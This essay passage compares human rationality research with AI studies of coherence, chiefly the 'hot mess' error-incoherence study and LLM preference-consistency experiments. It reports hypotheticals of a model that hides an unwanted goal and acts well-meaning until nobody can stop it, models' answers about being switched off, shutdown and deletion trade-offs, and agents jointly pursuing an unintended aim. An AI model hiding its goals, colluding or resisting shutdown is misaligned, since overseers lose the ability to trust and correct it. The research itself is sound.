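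A bias unrelated to ability might also not be a mistake. Slovic and Tversky proposed in 1974 that the better people understand a principle of rational choice, the more likely they are to follow it. Stanovich and West (1999) applied this idea in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*. They examined whether abler and more reflective people chose as rational choice theory recommends, and they gave participants arguments for and against its recommendations. If able people honour sunk costs as often as anyone else, their choices don't support the rule against doing so, but those who have never thought about the rule haven't rejected it either.

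The results on myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side of an argument, bear more directly on how people think about their ends. Stanovich et al. (2013) report that this bias has very little relation to intelligence. In one task, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and more intelligent people did so to the same degree. West et al. (2012) found that people who scored higher on measures of cognitive sophistication had a larger bias blind spot, meaning they were more inclined to think of themselves as less biased than others, though in general they were no less biased. So the composer's intelligence shouldn't do much to reassure her friends that she has judged her ten years fairly. The studies don't suggest that she has judged wrongly either, since someone can argue one-sidedly for a pursuit that is worth the time.

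### Testing consistency with a budget

Economists can test a person's consistency without assuming what the person ought to want. Suppose the composer has 12 hours a week for sketching chess problems and writing a novel. In the first week, a sketch takes her one hour and a page takes two. In the second week, she has a new editor but doesn't have her chess books, so a sketch takes two hours and a page takes one.

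| Week | Hours per sketch | Hours per page | What she does | Hours this takes | Hours the other week's work would have taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 sketches, 5 pages | 12 | 9 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 5 sketches, 2 pages | 12 | 9 |

In the first week she could have produced five sketches and two pages in nine hours, and used the other three hours to do more of either. She produced two sketches and five pages instead, so she seems to prefer that combination. In the second week she produced five sketches and two pages, although two sketches and five pages would have left her three hours to spare. If she would always rather have more finished work than less, no utility function fits both choices.

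Economists call the rule she has broken the generalised axiom of revealed preference. They can measure how badly she broke it by how far her budget must shrink before the contradiction disappears. If each week had only nine hours, neither choice would prove that she strictly preferred one combination to the other. Nine hours is 75 per cent of her budget, so she scores 0.75 on an index where 1 means perfect consistency.

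Choi, Kariv and colleagues (*Who Is (More) Rational?*, 2013) gave a test of this kind to 1,182 Dutch adults from a panel designed to represent the population. Each participant made 25 choices online, dividing points between two accounts at varying relative prices. The computer then paid out one of the accounts, chosen at random with equal odds, for one of the 25 rounds. Participants scored 0.881 on average, so their budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent to remove the contradictions.

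Participants with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points higher than those with low incomes, the more educated scored 2.6 points higher than the less educated, and the young scored 5.1 points higher than the old. Among 467 participants who also took the cognitive reflection test, the correlation between consistency and test scores was 0.193. Choi and colleagues compare this with a 2009 study by Burks and colleagues, who gave people lists of choices about risk and delay. Each line of a list might offer a gamble or a guaranteed sum, with the sum rising from line to line. A consistent person switches from the gamble to the sum at most once and never switches back. The correlation between IQ and consistency in these choices was about 0.22. These correlations account for only 4 or 5 per cent of the variation in consistency between people, so abler people are somewhat more consistent on average,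 but many very able people contradict themselves more than less able people do.

More consistent people were also wealthier. In the published version of the study (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), as in the working paper, a standard deviation more consistency went with 15–19 per cent more household wealth. The relationship changed little after allowing for past income, education and attitudes to risk. More consistent people were also more likely to own a home, which Dutch tax law favours. These results suggest that the test measures something that matters outside the laboratory, though the study didn't test whether making people more consistent would make them wealthier. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) cites findings that poor decision-making predicts delinquency in adolescents and bankruptcy in adults.

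### Consistent but wasteful

The budget test detects little besides conflict between preferences. Choi and colleagues imagine someone who puts every point in the same account every time. This person gets a perfect score because a utility function that counts only the points in that account fits all the choices. Yet the person would take 60 points in the favourite account over 100 in the other, even though both accounts are equally likely to pay out. About 2.5 per cent of the participants almost always behaved like this.

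The researchers tested for this kind of mistake by adding a mirror image of every choice to each participant's record, with the two accounts exchanged. Anyone who had bought more of the expensive points than the cheap ones would contradict their own mirrored choice. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Adding choices cannot raise a score, but the size of the drop suggests that many people bought points wastefully as well as inconsistently. The combined score helps to identify when people choose poor means, provided they want money. Someone who loved the left-hand account for its own sake, as Rawls's grass counter loves counting, would not be making a mistake by buying its points at the higher price.

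Choi and colleagues note that people may also cope with a complicated problem by adopting an easy rule, and that their choices may then be consistent without reflecting what they really prefer. Someone who always splits the points equally never breaks the axiom, even if a little thought would have led them to choices they liked better. This supports Stanovich's suspicion that consistency is easier for a mind that takes less into account, in people as well as in animals. A high consistency score could therefore come from knowing clearly what one wants or from giving the choices little thought.

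Wealth doesn't measure the worth of a person's ends either. If the composer gave up law to compose chess problems, her choices could be perfectly consistent and still leave her much poorer than a lawyer whose choices are often inconsistent.

### Patience and keeping to a plan

Choices about delay seem closer to the question of how people use their time. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* reports that Frederick, who devised the original test in 2005, found that scores on it were related to people's preferences between immediate and delayed rewards. Kanazawa notes that in standard economics, a rational person discounts future money at the market rate of interest. If that rate is 1 per cent, she should prefer $102 in a year to $100 today, but most people would take the $100. When people buy cheap air conditioners and refrigerators that use more electricity, they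 act as though they discounted the future at rates from 5.1 to 825 per cent a year. Kanazawa thinks preferring immediate rewards made sense when food rotted and people who owed favours might die before repaying them.

However, an agent can be very impatient without being inconsistent. Suppose that on Sunday the composer compares a pleasant evening on Tuesday, worth 10 to her when it comes, with the satisfaction of a finished problem on Wednesday, worth 14. She can't have both, because finishing the problem would take up Tuesday evening. If she halves the value of anything for each day she has to wait, the pleasant evening is worth 2.5 to her on Sunday and the finished problem 1.75. On Tuesday the evening is worth 10 and the problem 7. On both days she prefers the pleasant evening, so she never makes a plan that she will abandon.

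Suppose instead that she divides each value by one plus the number of days she has to wait. On Sunday the evening is worth 3.3 and the problem 3.5, so she plans to work. On Tuesday the evening is worth 10 and the problem 7, so she puts the work off, though she has learned nothing new since Sunday. This looks like ordinary procrastination, and it is a conflict between her preferences at different times. A test that only shows that someone chose a smaller, sooner reward can't distinguish her from the steadily impatient composer. Researchers would need to ask for the same choice twice, once in advance and once when the moment came.

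Choi and colleagues collected two pieces of evidence that bear on how people spend their time, although neither records it directly. Participants who took longer over their choices weren't more consistent (the correlation was −0.075). The panel also completed a conscientiousness questionnaire, with statements such as "I do chores right away". Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on conscientiousness had about 9 per cent more wealth, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no relationship. Controlling for conscientiousness barely changed the link between consistency and wealth. So people who do their chores promptly may not be the ones who choose most consistently, and the two habits need to be studied separately.

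A diary of how gifted adults divide the week between work, family and leisure would come closer to the composer's case, but the hours alone wouldn't show whether anyone had made a mistake. Two brilliant engineers might each work 60 hours a week, one because she never manages to follow her Monday plan to be home by six, and the other because she wants exactly that week. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask what each had intended and whether she would choose the same week again. Even if both were content, the diary wouldn't show whether engineering was worth the 60 hours.

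## The claim that smarter agents behave less coherently

Stanovich's idea that complex minds find consistency harder has a counterpart in AI research. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that agents tend to behave less coherently as they become more intelligent. If he is right, a highly intelligent machine whose goal is to make titanium cubes is more likely to leave a factory half built, switch to something else and undermine its own efforts than to cover a planet with factories.

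He argues that pursuing only one goal is a very strict constraint that gets harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. He also observes that when the language models of the time did something unexpected, they were almost never pursuing a clear rival goal. Their behaviour was badly thought out, and a small change to the prompt or to the random numbers used to generate the answer could alter it.

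### Ranking sixty entities

To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five raters, one of whom had also helped make the list, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six other people ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell the raters what he expected to find, and he gave each of them the list in a random order.

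He then averaged each entity's ranks. The more intelligent one group of raters considered a living creature, including people, the less coherent the other group tended to consider it. He found the same relation among institutions and among machine learning models. At the same level of intelligence, however, the raters thought machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures. Comparisons across categories are especially unreliable, because at least one rater had no way to compare organisations with individual humans except to rank every organisation as more intelligent.

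The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the relation between the two was still larger than the standard errors, but he suspects that the raters understood the question about coherence differently. He had asked it in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself.

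A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 LessWrong post, pointed out that an agent can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A rater who had a single utility function in mind would place a doctor with three children and a garden below Rawls's grass counter, who has one simple goal, even if none of the doctor's plans got in the way of the others. By contrast, someone who vows every January to give up chess and takes it up again every February does undermine herself.

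Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive, because it records the opinions of a few people with similar backgrounds. He adds that raters may mistake purposes they don't understand for a lack of purpose. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but they do many more things that people can't explain. Simpler agents, such as anemones, also have fewer ways to behave incoherently. For example, a person can leave a window open with the heating on, but a thermostat can't.

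The way the raters' colleagues drew up the lists could also have produced part of the relation. Suppose that half of all companies are clever and half are single-minded, and that the two qualities are unrelated. Companies with neither quality rarely become well known, so people don't think to list them. Half of the clever companies on the list are then single-minded, compared with all of the others. This makes cleverness and single-mindedness seem opposed, although they are unrelated among companies as a whole. The same effect is less likely to explain the result for animals, because people know of plenty of animals that are neither clever nor single-minded.

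### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for the relation in what AI models do instead of in what people think of them. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They had each model attempt the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, which gives the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average. For a set of questions, the researchers add up the variances and divide by the total error.

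Suppose the chess composer has a problem whose solution takes 10 moves, and she repeatedly asks two programs how many moves it takes. The older program outputs 14 half the time and 18 the other half. The newer one outputs 10 and 12 equally often.

| Program | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 16 | 36 | 4 | 40 | 10% |
| Newer | 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

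The newer program has less bias and less variance, and even its worst answer is closer to the correct one than the older program's best. But variance accounts for half of its error, compared with a tenth of the older program's, because bias has shrunk more than variance has.

The measure gives odd results when each attempt simply passes or fails, as on the coding tests in the study. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, made up of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence on that test is therefore p. A model that always fails scores 0, and a model that improves from passing half the time to passing nine times in ten goes from 50 to 90 per cent.

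Hägele and colleagues hoped the division would separate two kinds of misbehaving machine. Suppose developers want a machine to cure diseases. If it makes titanium cubes on every attempt, its error is all bias, and it seems to have a goal of its own. If it makes cubes on one attempt, writes a poem on the next and switches itself off on the third, most of its error is probably variance, and it is hard to say it has any goal.

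### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were then among the leading reasoning models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software problems (SWE-bench Verified), and questions about the models' own attitudes to matters such as survival. The models usually attempted each item at least 30 times. On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula suited to probabilities and let the leading models give a probability for each option. A model could then give two answers similar probabilities on every attempt, instead of switching between them.

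On all of these tasks, error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Models tend to reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty might explain this, though not obviously, because hard questions can also produce consistent mistakes. For example, most people who get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong give the same answer, ten cents.

To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent. They got the same result on the coding tasks when they split the attempts by the number of actions the model took. This effect therefore differs from overthinking that lowers accuracy.

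*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. Suppose a question has four options, and a plausible case for one of them takes two lines, while a case for any of the others takes a page. Short attempts will mostly end at the same option, while long attempts can end at any of the four. The pattern would then come from the question and would not be evidence about the model.

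The researchers' results also suggest that thinking longer doesn't directly cause inconsistency. When they raised the reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. They think a larger budget may give a model more chance to correct itself. So errors in long attempts are likely to be inconsistent, but making a model think longer may make its errors slightly more consistent.

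The questions about the models' attitudes test more directly whether the models have settled ends. Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers to a question about being disconnected on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable, so it isn't typical. But anyone who saw only one answer could easily have concluded that the model had a firm view about being switched off. When models answered such questions in their own words, their answers also generally varied more in meaning as the reasoning got longer.

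### Larger models

If intelligence made errors less consistent, larger models in the same family should have higher error-incoherence on the same questions. Hägele and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and on the easy questions their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed flat or rose with size, and the trend was noisy. The Gemma3 and Llama3 families gave broadly similar results, except that Llama3 showed no rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

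Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the improvement on easy questions. Hägele and colleagues assume that every key is right. If one is wrong, a model that reliably gives the correct answer is marked wrong every time, and the calculation counts this as bias. Suppose 2 of 100 pass-or-fail questions have wrong keys. A small model gets each of the other 98 right 90 per cent of the time, and a large model gets each right 99 per cent of the time. Both models are always marked wrong on the 2 questions with wrong keys. Error-incoherence is then about 75 per cent for the small model and 33 per cent for the large one. The large model seems more consistent only because those 2 questions account for most of its error.

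According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 of the coding benchmark's problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. These faulty tests make the benchmark's exact percentages hard to trust, but they don't overturn the finding about longer reasoning, which also appears on other tasks.

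Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, ranging from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by taking many small steps downhill. Each network then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so scatter among the finishing points made up a growing share of the error. They infer that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

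This is the closest the study comes to observing an agent pursue a goal. But every training example showed a step towards the same place, so the networks had little chance to learn a different goal. The result is better evidence of how well a network follows a goal it has learned than of which goal a machine would learn from messier training.

### Averaging over attempts

Combining several attempts can make errors more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each graduate-level science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If the composer averaged four answers from the newer program, its variance would fall from 1 to 0.25 and its error-incoherence from 50 to 20 per cent, but the average answer would still be 11, which is wrong.

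Averaging works only when the agent can repeat the task. A model can't average ten versions of an email after it has sent one, and the composer can't live the same decade four times. When actions can't be repeated, small errors can accumulate over a long series, unless the agent notices and corrects them. An able agent might reduce these errors by testing its plans in imagination first, or by running many copies of itself and comparing their answers.

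Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at hard tasks, the failures will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post about the study, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The researchers make an exception for goals that developers train into a system by mistake. If the counter can't tell hollow cubes from solid ones, for example, better training would make the machine produce hollow cubes more reliably, and nearly all of its error would be bias. They therefore think badly chosen training goals deserve relatively more attention.

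### Whether error-incoherence is incoherence

RobertM objected in a February 2026 LessWrong post that the study doesn't measure coherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has perfectly consistent errors. By the study's measure, a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias is highly incoherent, although it hardly ever goes wrong. He sees no reason to think such a model wouldn't pursue goals that people dislike. A commenter added that varied behaviour can be the best policy, as in rock, paper, scissors, where a player has to choose at random to be hard to predict.

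If the composer went round the same cycle of letters, novel and chess every day, her behaviour wouldn't vary, though she would lose ten hours each time. Error-incoherence therefore can't reveal a preference cycle that an agent follows consistently. Conversely, an archer who always aims at the centre but has shaky hands would score close to 1 on this measure, although nobody would say she had conflicting goals.

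Bias also depends on which target someone chooses. The composer's ten years of chess were one large, consistent error by the standard of her friends, who wanted her to write novels, but may have involved hardly any error by the standard of her own aim. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They used tasks with clear right answers, so they couldn't measure the bias of open-ended or hidden goals.

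RobertM also disputes the claim that larger models are often more incoherent. By his count, coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. He points out that Gemma3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. He thinks the upward trends for Qwen3 look like noise. He accepts that the study could honestly have reported that incoherence rises with task length.

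One of the researchers replied, agreeing with some of these points. The researcher said that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. The team hadn't studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post describes the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

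A longer reply under RobertM's post apologised for the blog post but defended the paper. It counted the survey and the small networks as two settings in which more able systems had less coherent errors, against one mixed result for language models. This tally is weak because the survey records opinions about a different property and the networks had one narrow task. The results for language models should count most, and they don't show that ability makes errors either more or less coherent overall.

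The two sides also disagree about how far anyone can extrapolate. The paper argues that systems which steadily minimise a fixed quantity are a vanishingly small part of all possible systems, so we shouldn't expect AI to become one without a lot of effort. RobertM answers, quoting a reply he got from Claude, that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, and training has produced those. The researcher agreed that developers have to work for every such property, but said this was his point. He thinks nobody knows whether training will make a system good at pursuing goals before giving it the right goal. He expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

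That may be a reasonable bet when the trend is clear and the systems stay similar. Here the trend with size is unclear, and the tests cover only behaviour that researchers can see. Suppose a machine wants cubes but does its best at medicine until nobody can stop it. The researcher says that such a machine would err consistently, since it would always bring about the outcome it wanted. But during testing it would make no errors that revealed this. Any mistakes it made in medicine might be random, so it would look well-meaning but error-prone. RobertM is right that low bias on such tests can't rule out such a machine.

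The results still give some evidence about ordinary failures. Another commenter argued that if models became good at getting results before they acquired the right goals, we should expect them to fail consistently, because a skilled agent with a wrong goal has no reason to act at random. Finding mostly random errors on hard tasks is slight evidence against models developing in that order. The same commenter considered the finding extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be confused more often than it schemes.

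### Longer tasks

One commenter found the premise ridiculous because AI companies are competing to build models that stay coherent for longer on tests run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people would need to complete them. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

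A model probably could not achieve this if its errors kept accumulating. Suppose a task consists of half-hour stages, and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. To complete a one-hour task half the time, a model has to get each of the two stages right about 71 per cent of the time. To do the same on a 16-hour task, it has to get each of the 32 stages right about 98 per cent of the time. In real tasks, a mistake doesn't always ruin the result, so the model may instead have become better at noticing its mistakes and recovering from them. Either way, it has become better at directing many actions towards one result.

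The newest figures are uncertain. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A model with a 16-hour horizon may also finish a task much faster than a person would, so it hasn't necessarily kept to a purpose for 16 hours. And because METR sets the goal, a long horizon is evidence of skill in pursuing an assigned end, but doesn't show much about whether a model has stable ends of its own.

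Error-incoherence can rise even as horizons grow. Suppose one model always completes half of the 16-hour tasks and never completes the others, while another completes every task on half of its attempts. Both have a 50 per cent success rate at that length, but error-incoherence is 0 for the first and 50 per cent for the second. The horizon measures how often a model fails, while Hägele and colleagues measure whether it fails in the same way each time. In August 2026, a brief independent investigation by METR found that many AI agents had jointly pursued an aim their developer hadn't intended, so the failures of able systems aren't always scattered and aimless.

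Sohl-Dickstein himself allows that an agent could become both less coherent and more effective. He suggests that its effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction of that ability it applies coherently. An agent with an ability of 10 that applies 80 per cent of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one with an ability of 100 that applies only 30 per cent coherently has an effectiveness of 30. The second agent is nearly four times as effective despite being less coherent, and a machine like it could also be more dangerous. Time horizons are closer to a measure of effectiveness than of coherence, so they could keep growing even if the theory were true.

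## Whether more capable language models have more consistent preferences

Researchers also study models' preferences directly, because random mistakes don't show that a model's preferences conflict. They ask models to choose between outcomes and check whether the choices fit a single ranking. An influential 2025 study found that the choices fit better as models become more capable. Later tests, including one that reused some of the same outcomes, show a less clear pattern.

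### From forced choices to a utility function

In a forced-choice test, researchers show a model two outcomes labelled A and B and tell it to reply with one letter. The reply can vary, so they ask each question several times, swapping the order of the outcomes half the time. This gives a probability that the model chooses one outcome over the other. They then look for utilities that would produce these probabilities.

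Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assume that an outcome's utility varies from one attempt to the next, with a mean μ and a variance σ². If the variation follows a bell curve, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a model's mean utilities for a chess problem, a novel and a bundle of letters are 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. It will choose the chess problem over the novel 84 per cent of the time, the novel over the letters equally often, and the chess problem over the letters 98 per cent of the time.

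Researchers can also calculate how often a model's answers about three outcomes form an intransitive cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model answers by tossing a coin, the rate is 25 per cent, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The model in the example has a rate of about 4 per cent, although one utility scale describes it perfectly. To have a low rate, a model must therefore be decisive as well as consistent in its ranking. A better test of the ranking is to fit the utilities to some of the pairs and check whether they predict the model's choices between the others.

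### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. These make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked only about pairs chosen to be informative. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, from very small ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

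More capable models were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Cycles became much rarer, falling below 1 per cent in the largest models. A model that firmly chose a random winner for each pair would still have a cycle rate of 25 per cent, so decisiveness alone wouldn't produce the drop. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

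GPT-4o's rankings, and those of a smaller version of it, barely changed when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors to them or put them after pages of software code. The consistency therefore probably doesn't depend on the exact wording of the questions.

The choices about money and time fit the theory of rational choice less well. GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later, and its answers closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, the pattern that led the composer to plan an evening's work on Sunday and put it off on Tuesday. Hyperbolic discounting fitted more capable models better than less capable ones. However, every question offered the $1,000 immediately, so the experiment couldn't test whether a model would reverse its own plan.

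Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models ranked the outcomes more similarly. They suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text, which would make the similarity weaker evidence that intelligent minds converge on the same ends. Some convergence would also appear if weak models answered more erratically, since random rankings don't resemble one another.

### Strengthening one feature at a time

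In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) think that fitting utilities to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the earlier study and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. A ladder about recovery from an operation, for example, could run from hardly any improvement to full health.

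The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the ladders, revised some by hand, and kept the 100 that passed checks by GPT-5.5. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, asking about each pair 20 times, 10 in each order. The win rate of a step is the share of those trials in which the model chose it over the statement. Each model therefore produced 3,000 curves of seven win rates. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate this with two curves:

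| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The lower curve fails because the model chose step 5 slightly less often than step 4, although step 5 is better.

Across 16 models and settings, an average of 59.5 per cent of curves passed. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher step 97.3 per cent of the time, so they could usually tell which version was better. Some of their failures therefore seem to contradict their own rankings.

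OpenAI's GPT-5.4 comes in three sizes and lets users switch reasoning on or off. The table gives the share of curves that passed, followed by the share with a statistically reliable trend across the steps.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
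| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Mini did better than the standard model in both settings, and Nano with reasoning did better than the standard model without it. Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed the test on 60.0 per cent of curves. Size was therefore a poor guide to consistency. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more consistent, but they didn't test this.

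Reasoning predicted consistency better, though not in every model. It raised the pass rate slightly for Opus 4.6 and Nemotron-3-Super, but lowered it from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent for GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Most of the evidence for a large benefit comes from the GPT-5.4 family.

A model can also pass without responding to the ladder. If it rejects all seven versions every time, its win rates are all zero and never fall. Rejecting them all may be reasonable when the alternative is saving a child's life. But Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate and unusually flat average curves, and reasoning reduced the share of GPT-5.4 curves with a reliable trend. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from models ignoring the differences between steps more consistently.

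Conversely, a failed curve needn't contain a preference cycle. A drop from 0.90 to 0.85 means that one answer in 20 changed, and the model still chose the better version over the statement 85 per cent of the time. Passing a whole curve requires six steps without a fall. If each step had the same independent chance of avoiding a fall, an average pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean that about 92 per cent of steps avoided one. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that their test is strict and report that a curve that never falls usually fits the win rates closely. Their results therefore suggest that the models' choices roughly track which version is better, but unreliably.

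The results also varied by subject. With reasoning on, an average of 89 per cent of models' curves about life and species passed, but only 39 per cent of those about personal freedom did. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models learn contradictory values from texts on subjects people disagree about. This is plausible, but with only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom, a few awkward ones could have produced much of the difference.

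### Points, diagnoses and prices

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested whether models give up one thing for another. They told a model to maximise its points in a game where it chose 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. In some versions, choosing 3 also exposed the model to a threat of strength 0 to 10, such as deletion, shutdown or human oversight. In another version, choosing 2 earned it free time. They ran the game 50 times at each of the 11 strengths.

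The researchers tested eight models on six consequences and classified only five of the 48 combinations (10.4 per cent) as showing coherent preferences. They found no trade-off in 26. GPT-4o's choices varied significantly with the strength of all six consequences, but those of its successor, GPT-5, varied with only three. In the Gemini family, the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to all six, while the older Gemini 1.5 Pro responded to none.

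But a model that always takes the points isn't incoherent. Its choices fit a utility function that counts only points, and the instructions told it to maximise them. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points at every level of deletion above zero and otherwise kept taking them, which could fit a utility function that counts only points and deletion. GPT-4o went from always taking the points to never taking them as the threat of deletion grew, but the researchers classified this as a weak trade-off because the change wasn't steady. The study is therefore better evidence about which threats affect a model's choices than about whether its preferences conflict.

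Medical decisions test consistency more directly because a model's choice can conflict with its own estimate of the risk. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models to estimate how likely a patient was to have an illness and, separately, to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They used the answers to infer how heavily each model penalized a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

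Suppose a model assigns a loss of 10 to a missed illness, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a deferral. If it thinks a patient has a 20 per cent chance of being ill, ruling the illness out has an expected loss of 2, diagnosing it 0.8 and deferring 0.5, so the model should defer. Ruling the illness out would be inconsistent with its beliefs and preferences. The table shows how often decisions were consistent, using either the losses the model reported or those the researchers inferred.

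| Model | Reported costs | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

More reasoning made GPT-5 less consistent when it saw only the medical evidence, but perfectly consistent when the prompt included the probability it had estimated earlier. This suggests that it could weigh costs against probabilities but didn't always do so when the prompt left the probability out. Including the probability also changed the costs Yamin and colleagues inferred and made models less inclined to defer. A model can therefore be consistent within each version of a question but treat the same mistake as more serious in one version than in another. Some models also deferred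 almost every time under the basic prompt, and a model that does this can easily look consistent without weighing costs against probabilities.

Economists test for similar conflicts in prices and budgets. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If the person would pay $300 for a kayak and $500 for a bicycle, the most they would pay to exchange the kayak for the bicycle should be $200. The researchers concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises the models' answers. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so their answers could be inconsistent because they misunderstand people, even if their own preferences are consistent.

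*Utility Engineering* cites several earlier budget experiments in which models chose rationally, but notes that they covered only narrow sets of choices. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes extending such tests to a model's probability estimates and investment choices.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of these experiments record what a model chooses when asked, but those choices may have little effect on how it does other work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then had the models translate texts and write essays, grant abstracts and accident reports for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

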